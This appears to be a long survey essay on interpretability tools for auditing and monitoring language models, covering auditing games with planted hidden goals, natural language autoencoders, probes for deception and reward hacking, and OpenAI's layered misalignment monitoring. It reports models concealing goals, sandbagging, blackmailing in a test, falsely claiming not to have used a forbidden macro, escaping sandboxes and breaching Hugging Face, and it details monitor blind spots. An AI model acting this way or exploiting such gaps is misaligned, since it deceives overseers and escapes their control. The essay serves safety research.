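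*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was given its hidden goal. The model was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford research paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and, more harmfully, a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to work out that the model had learned about the reward models' biases and was exploiting them, not just notice a symptom such as the chocolate.

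Four teams searched for the flaw without knowing what it was, and three found it. This was encouraging, but access to the training data explains much of their success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on that access. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that interpretability tools had helped by leading the auditor back to the data that planted the goal.

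People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the human players with AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). According to *When AI Snitches*, an account of the work by the software company Maxim AI, the investigating agent found the root cause in 10 to 13 percent of its attempts. The rate rose to 42 percent when another agent pooled the findings of several investigations.

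These agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the invented paper. An SAE learns a dictionary entry for a concept only if the concept appears often enough in its training text, so the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents. A real auditor may have no such set of documents to search for, because the harmful data could be extremely rare or the flaw might not come from any particular data.

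### Explanations in plain English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that could find the goal without the data. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) does the same job as an SAE, but it rewrites activations as a short English text instead of a list of dictionary entries. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes a list of activations h and writes a text. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to produce the original activations, and its attempt is ĥ. Training makes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a closer match. The overall score is

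score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This procedure doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers prevented this by first training both networks on summaries written by Claude and then penalising the verbaliser for drifting from that style, which keeps the English fluent but doesn't make it accurate.

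Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, base their criticism on this gap, arguing that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence from a similar system by Chalnev. That system's texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet simple probes classified the same activations better.

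When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLA texts with what the model had been reading, they found false claims at a substantial rate, and more training didn't reduce it. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. An auditor can check claims about the input this way, but not claims about what the model intends, because there is no original to compare them with.

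Intervening on the model's activations helps with this problem. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA texts mentioned it. The researchers edited these texts to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering in a random direction.

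So the text had captured something that affects the model's choice. The researchers take it to be the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that it could equally be a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of answer, since all of these would respond to the same intervention. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

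### The game without the training data

The researchers returned to the model that seeks high scores from its reward model. They gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 an NLA trained only on generic text. Without access to the training data, agents found the root cause 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's text for that answer, which labelled the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

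This is the best evidence so far that an internal tool can find a planted goal without finding the data behind it. However, the NLA started as a copy of the model with the planted goal, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented paper. Also, agents that could search the pretraining data, which contained the documents, did well by searching alone, with no benefit from the NLA.

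A win rate of 12 to 15 percent is also hard to use. At 13 percent, ten independent attempts would have a 75 percent chance of producing at least one correct report. But on average nearly nine of the ten would be wrong, and a real auditor couldn't check them against a known answer.

Auditors would often have to examine a fine-tuned copy of a model that already has a natural language autoencoder (NLA). *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the original model's NLA still works on the copy, using 12 model organisms that hint at a secret word but never output it. The NLAs named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses an NLA to describe how the activations of such models differ from those of the originals, and recovers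 the word for most of them. The usual objection to these methods is that the tool might just reproduce the text the model is processing. It can't have copied a word that the model never outputs, but it might have guessed the word from the hints.

### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a more mechanical approach. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, either now or later in the text. For each layer they computed

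J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

which is a table of how much each number in the last layer changes when a number in the chosen layer changes slightly. The average runs over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later tokens. Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the weights that normally turn the last layer into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens described earlier leaves out J, as if every layer wrote in the same code as the last.

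Averaging over contexts separates the words a model is ready to use from the word it is about to output. Suppose a small push along some direction strongly raises the score of "fake" in a quarter of contexts and does nothing in the others. The average effect is still positive, so the lens lists "fake" even when the model is about to output something else.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a few of these word directions. A model with its J-space suppressed still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. The J-space also has limited capacity. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at a time. The researchers compare this with a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts a few items to many processes at once, but they take no position on whether models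 experience anything.

For the model from the auditing game, the lens's top 25 words at the start of the answer included "reward" and "bias", even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared for a version without the planted goal, and the logit lens found neither in the version with it. The researchers had the advantage of knowing which words to count. An auditor who didn't know would have had to pick them out of a list of mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

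A second model organism had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned in ways nobody had directly trained. On ordinary coding requests, its lens showed the words "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while a clean version showed essentially none of them. But these words already appeared after the model had trained only on documents describing such cheats, before reinforcement learning on coding tasks. They may therefore reflect what a model has read about rather than what it will do.

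### Fifty-six planted flaws

One or two model organisms can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They also trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or, for a stronger effect, by penalising confessions as well. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and was allowed a generous ten guesses.

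With nothing but a chat window, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools were all black-box. In each, a second model wrote many varied prompts that made the target do something unusual, such as continue a raw text (58.0 percent), write the user's next message (53.2 percent) or carry on from an opening someone else had chosen (51.6 percent). The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

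| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 percentage points |

White-box tools helped the agent on the easiest models and hindered it on the harder ones, but results varied widely around the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when specific laws came up, and the plain agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with SAEs and in 14 with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in English. With two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. Steering the model towards honesty made the agent less successful overall, because the model often claimed faults it didn't have and the agent investigated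 them.

Part of the problem lies with the agents. One model cheated by writing the expected test answers straight into its code. The SAE surfaced features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent responded with generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have got more from the same tool, so these results are a poor guide to what experts could do with white-box tools, though a fairly good guide to what the tools added to an automated audit in early 2026. The tests didn't include NLAs.

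### Audits before release

Developers often release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In its cards, Anthropic has mostly used evidence from inside the model to check whether behavioural tests can be trusted. Gurnee and colleagues extended the Sonnet 4.5 work with a scenario in which the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written a word, its J-space contained "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

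The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens related to tests and fiction. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In the large majority of runs, the model still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong. Recognising the test therefore accounted for a small part of its good behaviour here, which testers would have missed if they had relied on its record of no blackmail attempts.

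Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for unvoiced suspicions of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. They produced an NLA text for each of 50 random tokens in a response, and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of these texts mentioned it. Anthropic reports awareness in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion, and on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark. In ordinary use by people who had agreed to share their data, the figure was below 1 percent.

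Counting a response as aware if any one of its 50 texts is flagged makes the measure sensitive to small errors. If each text had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 5 percent of responses would count as aware. The researchers use the numbers to compare tests, not to estimate the true rate of suspicion. The measure changed in the expected direction when they steered the model towards or away from thinking about tests, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a model could detect that a prompt looks artificial, and respond to all these changes, without believing that it is being tested.

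Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to published notes on the card, *Claude Mythos Preview*, the model privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29 percent of test conversations. Earlier versions had behaved recklessly, for example by escaping a restricted environment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says interpretability tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in that behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which the model used a macro it had been told not to use, then added a variable to its script claiming that it hadn't. The NLA's texts described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task.

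In response, Anthropic used SAE features to flag training transcripts for signs of cheating and deception, according to *Section 4b*, another set of notes on the card. The most severe incidents came before the final changes to the model's training. A wiki page also called *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team that included interpretability researchers ran about a dozen checks.

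That delay briefly gave internal evidence a formal place in a deployment decision. It is much less clear whether such evidence has ever changed the decision. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake, and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions are wrong. The recklessness was visible in the model's behavior, but the internal finding made an innocent explanation, such as confusion, less likely. Anthropic did all this work on its own models, and outsiders are only starting to get comparable access, for instance under OpenAI's agreements of November 2026.

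### Flaws that nobody planted

There is reason to think that natural flaws look different inside a model from planted ones, in which case success at finding planted flaws would mean little. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues showing that training a model on one narrow thing makes easily readable changes to a small part of its internals. A flaw that develops gradually over a whole training run could be spread much more widely.

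The best counterexample comes from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. NLA texts showed that the model treated the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched, often with no good reason in the prompt. From this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. Nobody had planted this flaw, and the researchers used the internal evidence to decide where to look. But the behaviour was obvious to anyone reading the answers, and the model had no incentive to hide it.

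Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They collected unexpected behaviours that had arisen by themselves and explained them by editing the prompts and seeing what changed. They then asked agents to predict the results of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that just read the transcript. I would give this more weight than the language case because nobody picked the examples for having worked, though predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden goal.

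### When an audit finds nothing

How strongly a clean result suggests that a model is sound depends on the audit's chance of finding a flaw. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10 percent of models are deceptive, and that an audit never flags a sound one. If it catches 13 percent of deceptive models, like the NLA agents in the auditing game, a clean result lowers the chance of deception from 10 to 8.8 percent. With the 58 percent success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, the chance would fall to 4.5 percent. With the average success rate of 22 percent on the models that were hardest to audit, it would fall only to 8 percent.

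Repeating the audit helps only if the attempts fail for different reasons. In the auditing game, the output of NLAs that read a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the model's knowledge of reward models, but the output of NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. A hundred more attempts with the later layer would probably have missed that knowledge too. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated on three standard Claude models all read a layer two-thirds of the way through. That depth may be right for other goals, but an auditor can't know whether it is before finding one.

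These tools may also miss some goals entirely. An NLA can only report what it can put into words, and a model with a secret trigger may be unable to name the trigger even when a simpler tool can detect it. The J-lens is mostly limited to ideas that fit in a single token. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned habit could become so practised that it bypasses the J-space, as grammar does. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has heard that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts would take a missing explanation as proof of innocence.

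## Watching a model's activations while it runs

An audit before release covers only the situations someone thought to test. The factory robot in Hubinger's example has no plan for the jungle until it is there, so its owner might do better to keep reading its activations while it works. A developer who monitors a model this way doesn't have to guess in advance what will trigger bad behaviour, but must recognise that behaviour among millions of ordinary conversations quickly enough to respond.

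### How a probe becomes a monitor

Most work on monitoring activations uses probes, which are simple classifiers. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the usual way to start, which is to collect labelled examples and fit a logistic regression to the activations of one layer.

Labelling examples takes most of the effort in training a probe. To train one that detects requests for help with hacking, researchers need many requests that someone has marked as harmful or harmless. The harmless ones should include near misses, such as a request to fix a security hole, or the probe may learn to detect the topic instead of the intent. Real examples of bad behaviour are often scarce, so researchers commonly have a language model write artificial ones.

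The trained probe gives a score at every token, but the developer needs one verdict per conversation. Averaging the scores works well for short texts. Suppose a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 0.9 and everything else scores 0.1. In a conversation of 200 tokens the average is 0.5, but in one of 10,000 tokens it is 0.108, which looks harmless. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but every token becomes a chance for a false alarm. If each token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one, about 10 percent of harmless 10,000-token conversations would be flagged.

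The next step is to choose a threshold, the score above which the probe flags a conversation. *When benchmarks lie evaluating malicious prompt classifiers* describes a probe that counts a prompt as malicious if its score passes 0.5. A developer with live traffic may prefer to set the threshold by how many false alarms the staff can handle. To flag only 1 percent of harmless conversations, the developer runs the probe on a sample of them and picks the score that only 1 percent exceed. Conversations above the threshold then go to a slower reviewer, usually another language model, and sometimes to a person after that.

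The first stage takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations to answer. In Llama-3.3-70B, a layer has 8,192 activations per token, so a linear probe needs 8,192 multiplications per token. The model uses its 70 billion weights, so it does about 8 million times as much computation as the probe. A second language model has to process the whole conversation from scratch. If it is about as capable as the first, it could double the cost of running the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper.

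Tillman and Mossing also tried an intermediate option, adding a description of the monitoring task to the prompt and probing the activations that followed. This takes extra computation, but the probe needs fewer labelled examples. All these methods require access to the activations, so a business that rents a model through someone else's interface can't add its own probe.

### Lies, high stakes and cyberattacks

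Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, published in February 2025, did the most to draw attention to probes as lie detectors. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two simple datasets. In one, the model was instructed to be honest or dishonest. The other contained answers to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading from a manager or deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

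The probes had a ranking score of 0.96 to 0.999, depending on the test. (As in DeepMind's SAE experiments, this is the chance that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one.) With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat, they caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers. But ordinary chat is easy to tell apart from deception. An honest answer to a manager's question about insider trading is much more like the lie, and could set off the probe more often. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance too weak for a robust defence.

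Ranking scores are also misleadingly high when bad cases are rare. If 1,000 out of a million conversations are bad, a score of 0.999 means that a bad one ranks below about 1,000 good ones on average. At 0.96, it ranks below about 40,000.

*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* tests probes for a broader target, conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes were trained on artificial examples and had an average ranking score above 0.91 on unfamiliar kinds of real data, about as good as medium-sized language models used as monitors. Combining a probe with a language model worked better than either alone. Some errors suggest that the probes respond to individual words. For example, one probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit.

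DeepMind's Gemini paper, from January 2026, deals with cyberattacks, where false alarms are especially hard to avoid because attackers' requests closely resemble those of people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming requests. The researchers found that existing probes did badly when they moved from short inputs to long ones. The averaging example shows one way this can happen. Taking the maximum over the whole text fixed the length problem, but the probes also needed more varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with many turns. Pairing a probe with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy for the money.

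Google has used these findings to put probes into public versions of Gemini. Anthropic published a similar arrangement the same month in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where classifiers that need little computation screen all traffic and more demanding ones examine whatever looks suspicious. The system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic and used a fortieth of the computation of Anthropic's baseline classifier. The review *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* concludes from the two papers that such combinations can reduce both computation and errors. Both companies evidently think probes are worth using, which is better evidence that they are practical than any benchmark, although outsiders can't tell from this how many attacks get through.

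SAEs may also work better in live services than DeepMind's experiments suggested. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* describes probes built for the Japanese technology firm Rakuten to find personal information in messages to its AI agents. The researchers trained the probes on artificial messages, and those that used SAE features worked much better on real messages than the others did. DeepMind had found the reverse for harmful requests. Personal information may suit SAEs better because names and addresses are concrete things that an SAE can easily have features for.

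### When the written reasoning is a performance

A developer could monitor the model's chain of thought instead of its activations, as Segerie and Nanda recommended. This sometimes works very well. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test by OpenAI and Apollo in which anyone reading the chain of thought would have caught the model, which listed all ten correct answers there but submitted only five and changed two of those to wrong ones.

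But a model's written reasoning can also lag behind what its activations contain. In *Reasoning Theater* (March 2026), Siddharth Boppana and colleagues at Goodfire compared three ways to tell when a model has settled on an answer to a multiple-choice question. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations partway through the reasoning, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and they asked a second language model to work out the answer from the reasoning so far. They tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B.

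On easy general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict the answer long before the second model could work it out from the text. The title refers to this behavior, in which the model had in effect settled on an answer but kept writing as if it hadn't. On difficult science questions, the reasoning looked much more genuine, with the answer emerging as the model worked. The passages where the model changed its answer weren't just for show, since they occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift.

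The researchers then stopped the model once the probe was confident. This saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on easy questions and 30 percent on hard ones, with similar accuracy. This is good evidence that the probes were detecting the answer rather than some accident of the text.

For safety, the finding is narrower than the title suggests. Padding out an easy answer isn't deceit, and someone who read to the end would still learn what the model had decided. The questions also had a fixed set of possible answers, which gave the researchers all the labels they needed, but nobody has such labels for a model's unstated intentions. Anthropic's NLAs need no labels and come closer to what a safety monitor would look for, despite the false claims in their texts. The Decoder reports that the NLAs indicated that models were aware of being tested in more than 5 percent of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations,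 while in most of the evaluations the models almost never expressed this awareness in writing.

### Catching models that cheat

Reward hacking is a common form of misbehaviour in AI agents, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports it in 50 to 96 percent of runs across three leading open models and three common tests for agents. That range depends on a broad definition, which covers copying a solution from memory, recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. A model can do the last two without cheating.

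The researchers looked for an internal signal by taking two kinds of simple artificial code examples and subtracting the average activations for one kind from those for the other. They then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that most activated the resulting direction. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an AI system that hid information in images to retrieve later.

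These passages have nothing to do with the code the direction came from, so the direction seems to represent a general idea of gaming a measure. But the passages are about cheating, and a model could have the same idea active because it is reading about cheating or deciding not to cheat. Goodfire says its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by language models that monitor the chain of thought. To show that a probe detects the act of cheating and not the topic, researchers would want to test it on many runs where a model considers a shortcut and rejects it.

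Even a probe that detects the right thing needs a threshold. At one threshold, a hypothetical monitor might catch 94 percent of bad sessions and wrongly flag 8.7 percent of good ones. At a stricter threshold, it might catch 93 percent and wrongly flag 5.5 percent.

Suppose a million sessions include 1,000 bad ones. The first threshold catches 940 of them and flags about 86,900 good sessions. The second catches 930 and flags about 54,900 good sessions. The first finds 10 more bad sessions but raises about 32,000 more false alarms.

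### Why most alarms are false

Even at the stricter threshold, only 930 of about 55,900 alarms are real, or 1.7 percent. The monitor flags only 5.5 percent of good sessions, but there are 999 good sessions for every bad one. If half of all sessions were bad, as in the least affected of Goodfire's tests for agents, 94 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be real. A probe that is nearly sufficient for finding cheats in a training run can therefore be far from sufficient for monitoring the public's use of a chatbot.

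A second stage has to remove almost all the false alarms without dismissing many real ones. After the first stage, the odds that a flagged session is bad are 930 to 54,945, or about 1 to 59. If the second stage passes on a share s of the bad sessions it receives and a share f of the good ones, the odds become

(s / f) × (1 / 59)

For half of the final alarms to be real, s has to be 59 times f. With s at 95 percent, f can be at most 1.6 percent. The table shows how the result depends on the share of false alarms that the second stage clears:

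| Second stage | Bad sessions flagged | Good sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 930 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| Clears 90% of false alarms | 884 | 5,495 | 14% |
| Clears 98.4% | 884 | 879 | 50% |
| Clears 99.8% | 884 | 110 | 89% |

The second stage's task is harder than it would be on ordinary traffic, because the only good sessions it sees are those that already look bad to the probe. If it makes the same mistakes as the probe, it will clear few of those sessions. However, *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 study, found that the errors of probes were uncorrelated with those of classifiers that read the text, so a reviewer that reads the text should be able to correct many of the probe's mistakes.

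The reviewer reads only 5.6 percent of sessions. If reviewing a session costs as much as running it, this adds 5.6 percent to the bill, while reviewing every session would double it. But the reviewer never sees the 70 bad sessions that the probe missed.

### Misbehaviour that nobody has labelled

Those 70 matter more because they are more likely to be kinds of misbehaviour missing from the training examples than a random selection. In a comment on later work, Goldowsky-Dill points out that every type of monitoring becomes much harder if you don't know what you are looking for. Language models used as monitors also improve a lot when given examples. But they can follow a general instruction to look for unauthorised actions, while a linear probe depends entirely on its examples.

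For this reason, testing a probe on random examples held back from its training dataset does little to show how it will perform in use. Researchers get a better estimate by holding back whole types of input, as Smith and colleagues did with their jailbreaks, but they can only hold back types that someone has collected.

A probe may also detect less than it appears to. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* reports that the internal features that helped predict agents' risky actions included signals about password changes and account permissions. The post raises the question of whether such probes partly recover evidence that is already in the text. A probe like that would still be a substitute for reading the text that takes less compute, but it wouldn't help when a model's text shows no sign of risky behavior, the case that originally motivated examining activations. Researchers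 could test for this by training a text classifier on the same examples and checking whether the probe catches anything the classifier misses.

### OpenAI's four layers

In July 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's internal models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring those evaluations for misaligned behaviour. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, describes its expanded monitoring system.

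The system has four layers, each more expensive than the one before. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a detailed account in Spanish, they work as follows:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, tuned to catch as much as possible at the cost of extra false alarms.
- Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, its chain of thought and its use of tools.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the agent's whole history and run code to check what happened.
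- Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends layer 1 a random 5 percent of the traffic that the probes don't flag. In the example of a million sessions, this would nearly double the reviewer's work, from about 56,000 sessions to 103,000, and find only three or four of the 70 bad sessions that the probes missed. The sample is mainly useful for learning what kinds of misalignment the probes miss. If several of the cases it found had something in common, OpenAI could label more of that kind and retrain the probes.

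NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the most advanced reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of OpenAI's coding tool Codex skip the layer 0 probes and go directly to the language model. OpenAI therefore gives the training runs it worries about most a full review, without relying on a probe to decide what needs one.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging for the system as a whole but weak evidence for probes, because Diario TI's account doesn't specify which layer triggered the alert. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, on an incident it had already studied closely, and nobody outside the company has published a validation.

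A real case in September is more convincing because OpenAI didn't know about it beforehand. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training exploited a network fault to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. If that run skipped layer 0, as the most advanced runs now do, the probes played no part in detecting it.

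METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, tested an earlier version of the monitoring in July and August and found gaps in its coverage. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of them. By 18 November, OpenAI was reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools.

False alarms still limit what the system can do. Diario TI reports that only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake someone at night. Alerts for most other traffic reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned alerts off for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. A false alarm at night would then interrupt the agent's work if no one was awake to review it.

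## Using interpretability to shape training

A developer whose monitor catches a model cheating will usually want to train the model to stop, and the monitor's readings are an obvious training signal. In 2019 Olah hoped that engineers would one day design models deliberately and give them feedback on how they reached an answer. Amodei prefers to keep interpretability out of training so it can serve as an independent test. The disagreement became more heated in February 2026, when Goodfire published a plan to build new training methods around interpretability.

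### Choosing the training data

Developers can act on what they learn from a model's internals by changing only the training data. When Anthropic's model kept switching languages, for example, researchers used NLA texts to trace the problem to badly translated training prompts. It would be better to find such examples before training. In June 2026 Goodfire announced "predictive data debugging", a method for predicting what a model would learn from a dataset.

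Reading the training data is often not enough to predict how a model will behave. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, cites work by Owain Evans's group on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example also misbehaves in unrelated situations. In reinforcement learning, there may be no fixed dataset to read, because the model produces its own examples during training.

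Filtering data with a probe creates little pressure for a model to evade the probe, since training doesn't reward the model for representing a trait differently. But if a dataset contains 1,000 flattering answers and the probe finds 900 of them, the model still trains on the other 100. It may then learn to flatter in the ways that the probe is worst at detecting.

### Steering so that a trait isn't learned

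Sometimes data that the developer wants to keep also contains the unwanted trait. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a 2025 method for such cases, called persona vectors. Given only a plain-language description of a trait, the method finds a corresponding direction in the residual stream. Developers can subtract this persona vector from a finished model's activations to suppress the trait. Counterintuitively, they can also add it during fine-tuning, which can stop the model from learning the trait at all.

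A toy example shows why. Suppose the model's reading along the flattery direction is r, which starts at 0, and that the training answers are flattering enough to call for a reading of 3. The error is then

(3 − r)²

and training adjusts the weights until r reaches 3. Now suppose the developer adds 3 along that direction by hand throughout the training. The error becomes

(3 − (r + 3))² = r²

which is already 0, so nothing pushes the weights towards flattery. The model still learns whatever else the answers teach. Once training ends, the developer stops adding the vector and the reading goes back to 0. If the developer had added only 2, the model would have learned the remaining 1. It would also learn any part of the trait that lies along some other direction, so the method is only as good as the vector.

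Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) does the opposite by removing the unwanted directions from the activations during training, so that the model has to fit the data without them. Nanda, who worked on CAFT, says that it seems to work to some extent, and explains why in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Training tends to find the easiest solution, so an intervention has to be very robust if the model can only do well by getting round it. If there is another good way to fit the data, getting round the intervention only has to be harder than learning that alternative. Nanda therefore expects such techniques to work better when they influence how a model generalises from its data than when they are used to stop it learning something it needs to fit the data.

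### Features as Rewards

A more direct method is to reward the model according to a probe's output. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire tried this on hallucinations, which are false claims that a model states as fact. A program can easily check the answer to a maths problem, but checking a long answer about history means looking up dozens of claims. The researchers wanted to know whether a model's activations contain a good enough signal of doubt to replace most of that checking.

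The researchers used Google's Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to decide which were false. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate these judgements. One probe finds the claims in a text, and another estimates the chance that each is false.

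When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a separate prompt asking it to maintain the claim, retract it or correct it. Two more probes grade the response, one for retractions and one for corrections. They are separate because a good retraction only has to identify the error and admit uncertainty, while a good correction has to supply a fact that is true. The reward is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

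The original Gemma scores the text for legibility and relevance. Because the scores are multiplied together, gibberish that mistakenly got a high score from the probe would still receive very little reward.

The most important design choice is to run the reward probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the response, rather than on those of the model being trained. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by changing the text it writes, not by changing its internal representations alone.

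After 360 steps of training, the full system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of this reduction didn't come from changes to the model's weights. Of every 100 false claims by the original model, training alone removed 10, with no probes running. Another 35 never appeared because the system inserts corrections into the answer as the model writes it, and the model is more careful after reading them. The corrections themselves resolved 13, leaving 42. The system also generates 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and uses the probes to pick one, although dropping this step made the results only slightly worse.

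An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of roughly 31 percent, so training added something, but a developer who used the trained weights without the monitoring would get only the 10 percent reduction. The probes caught only 56 percent of the trained model's false claims. Of the false claims it was asked about, the model corrected 22 percent, properly retracted 36 percent and mishandled the rest.

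Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to grade the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000, whereas their probes cost about $3,800. The probes were also better graders than Gemma itself. When the original model generated 256 responses to each false claim, choosing among them by probe gave a success rate almost 15 percentage points higher than choosing by Gemma's written marks out of ten. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about which response is better that is missing from its written marks.

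### Side effects and the state of the probe

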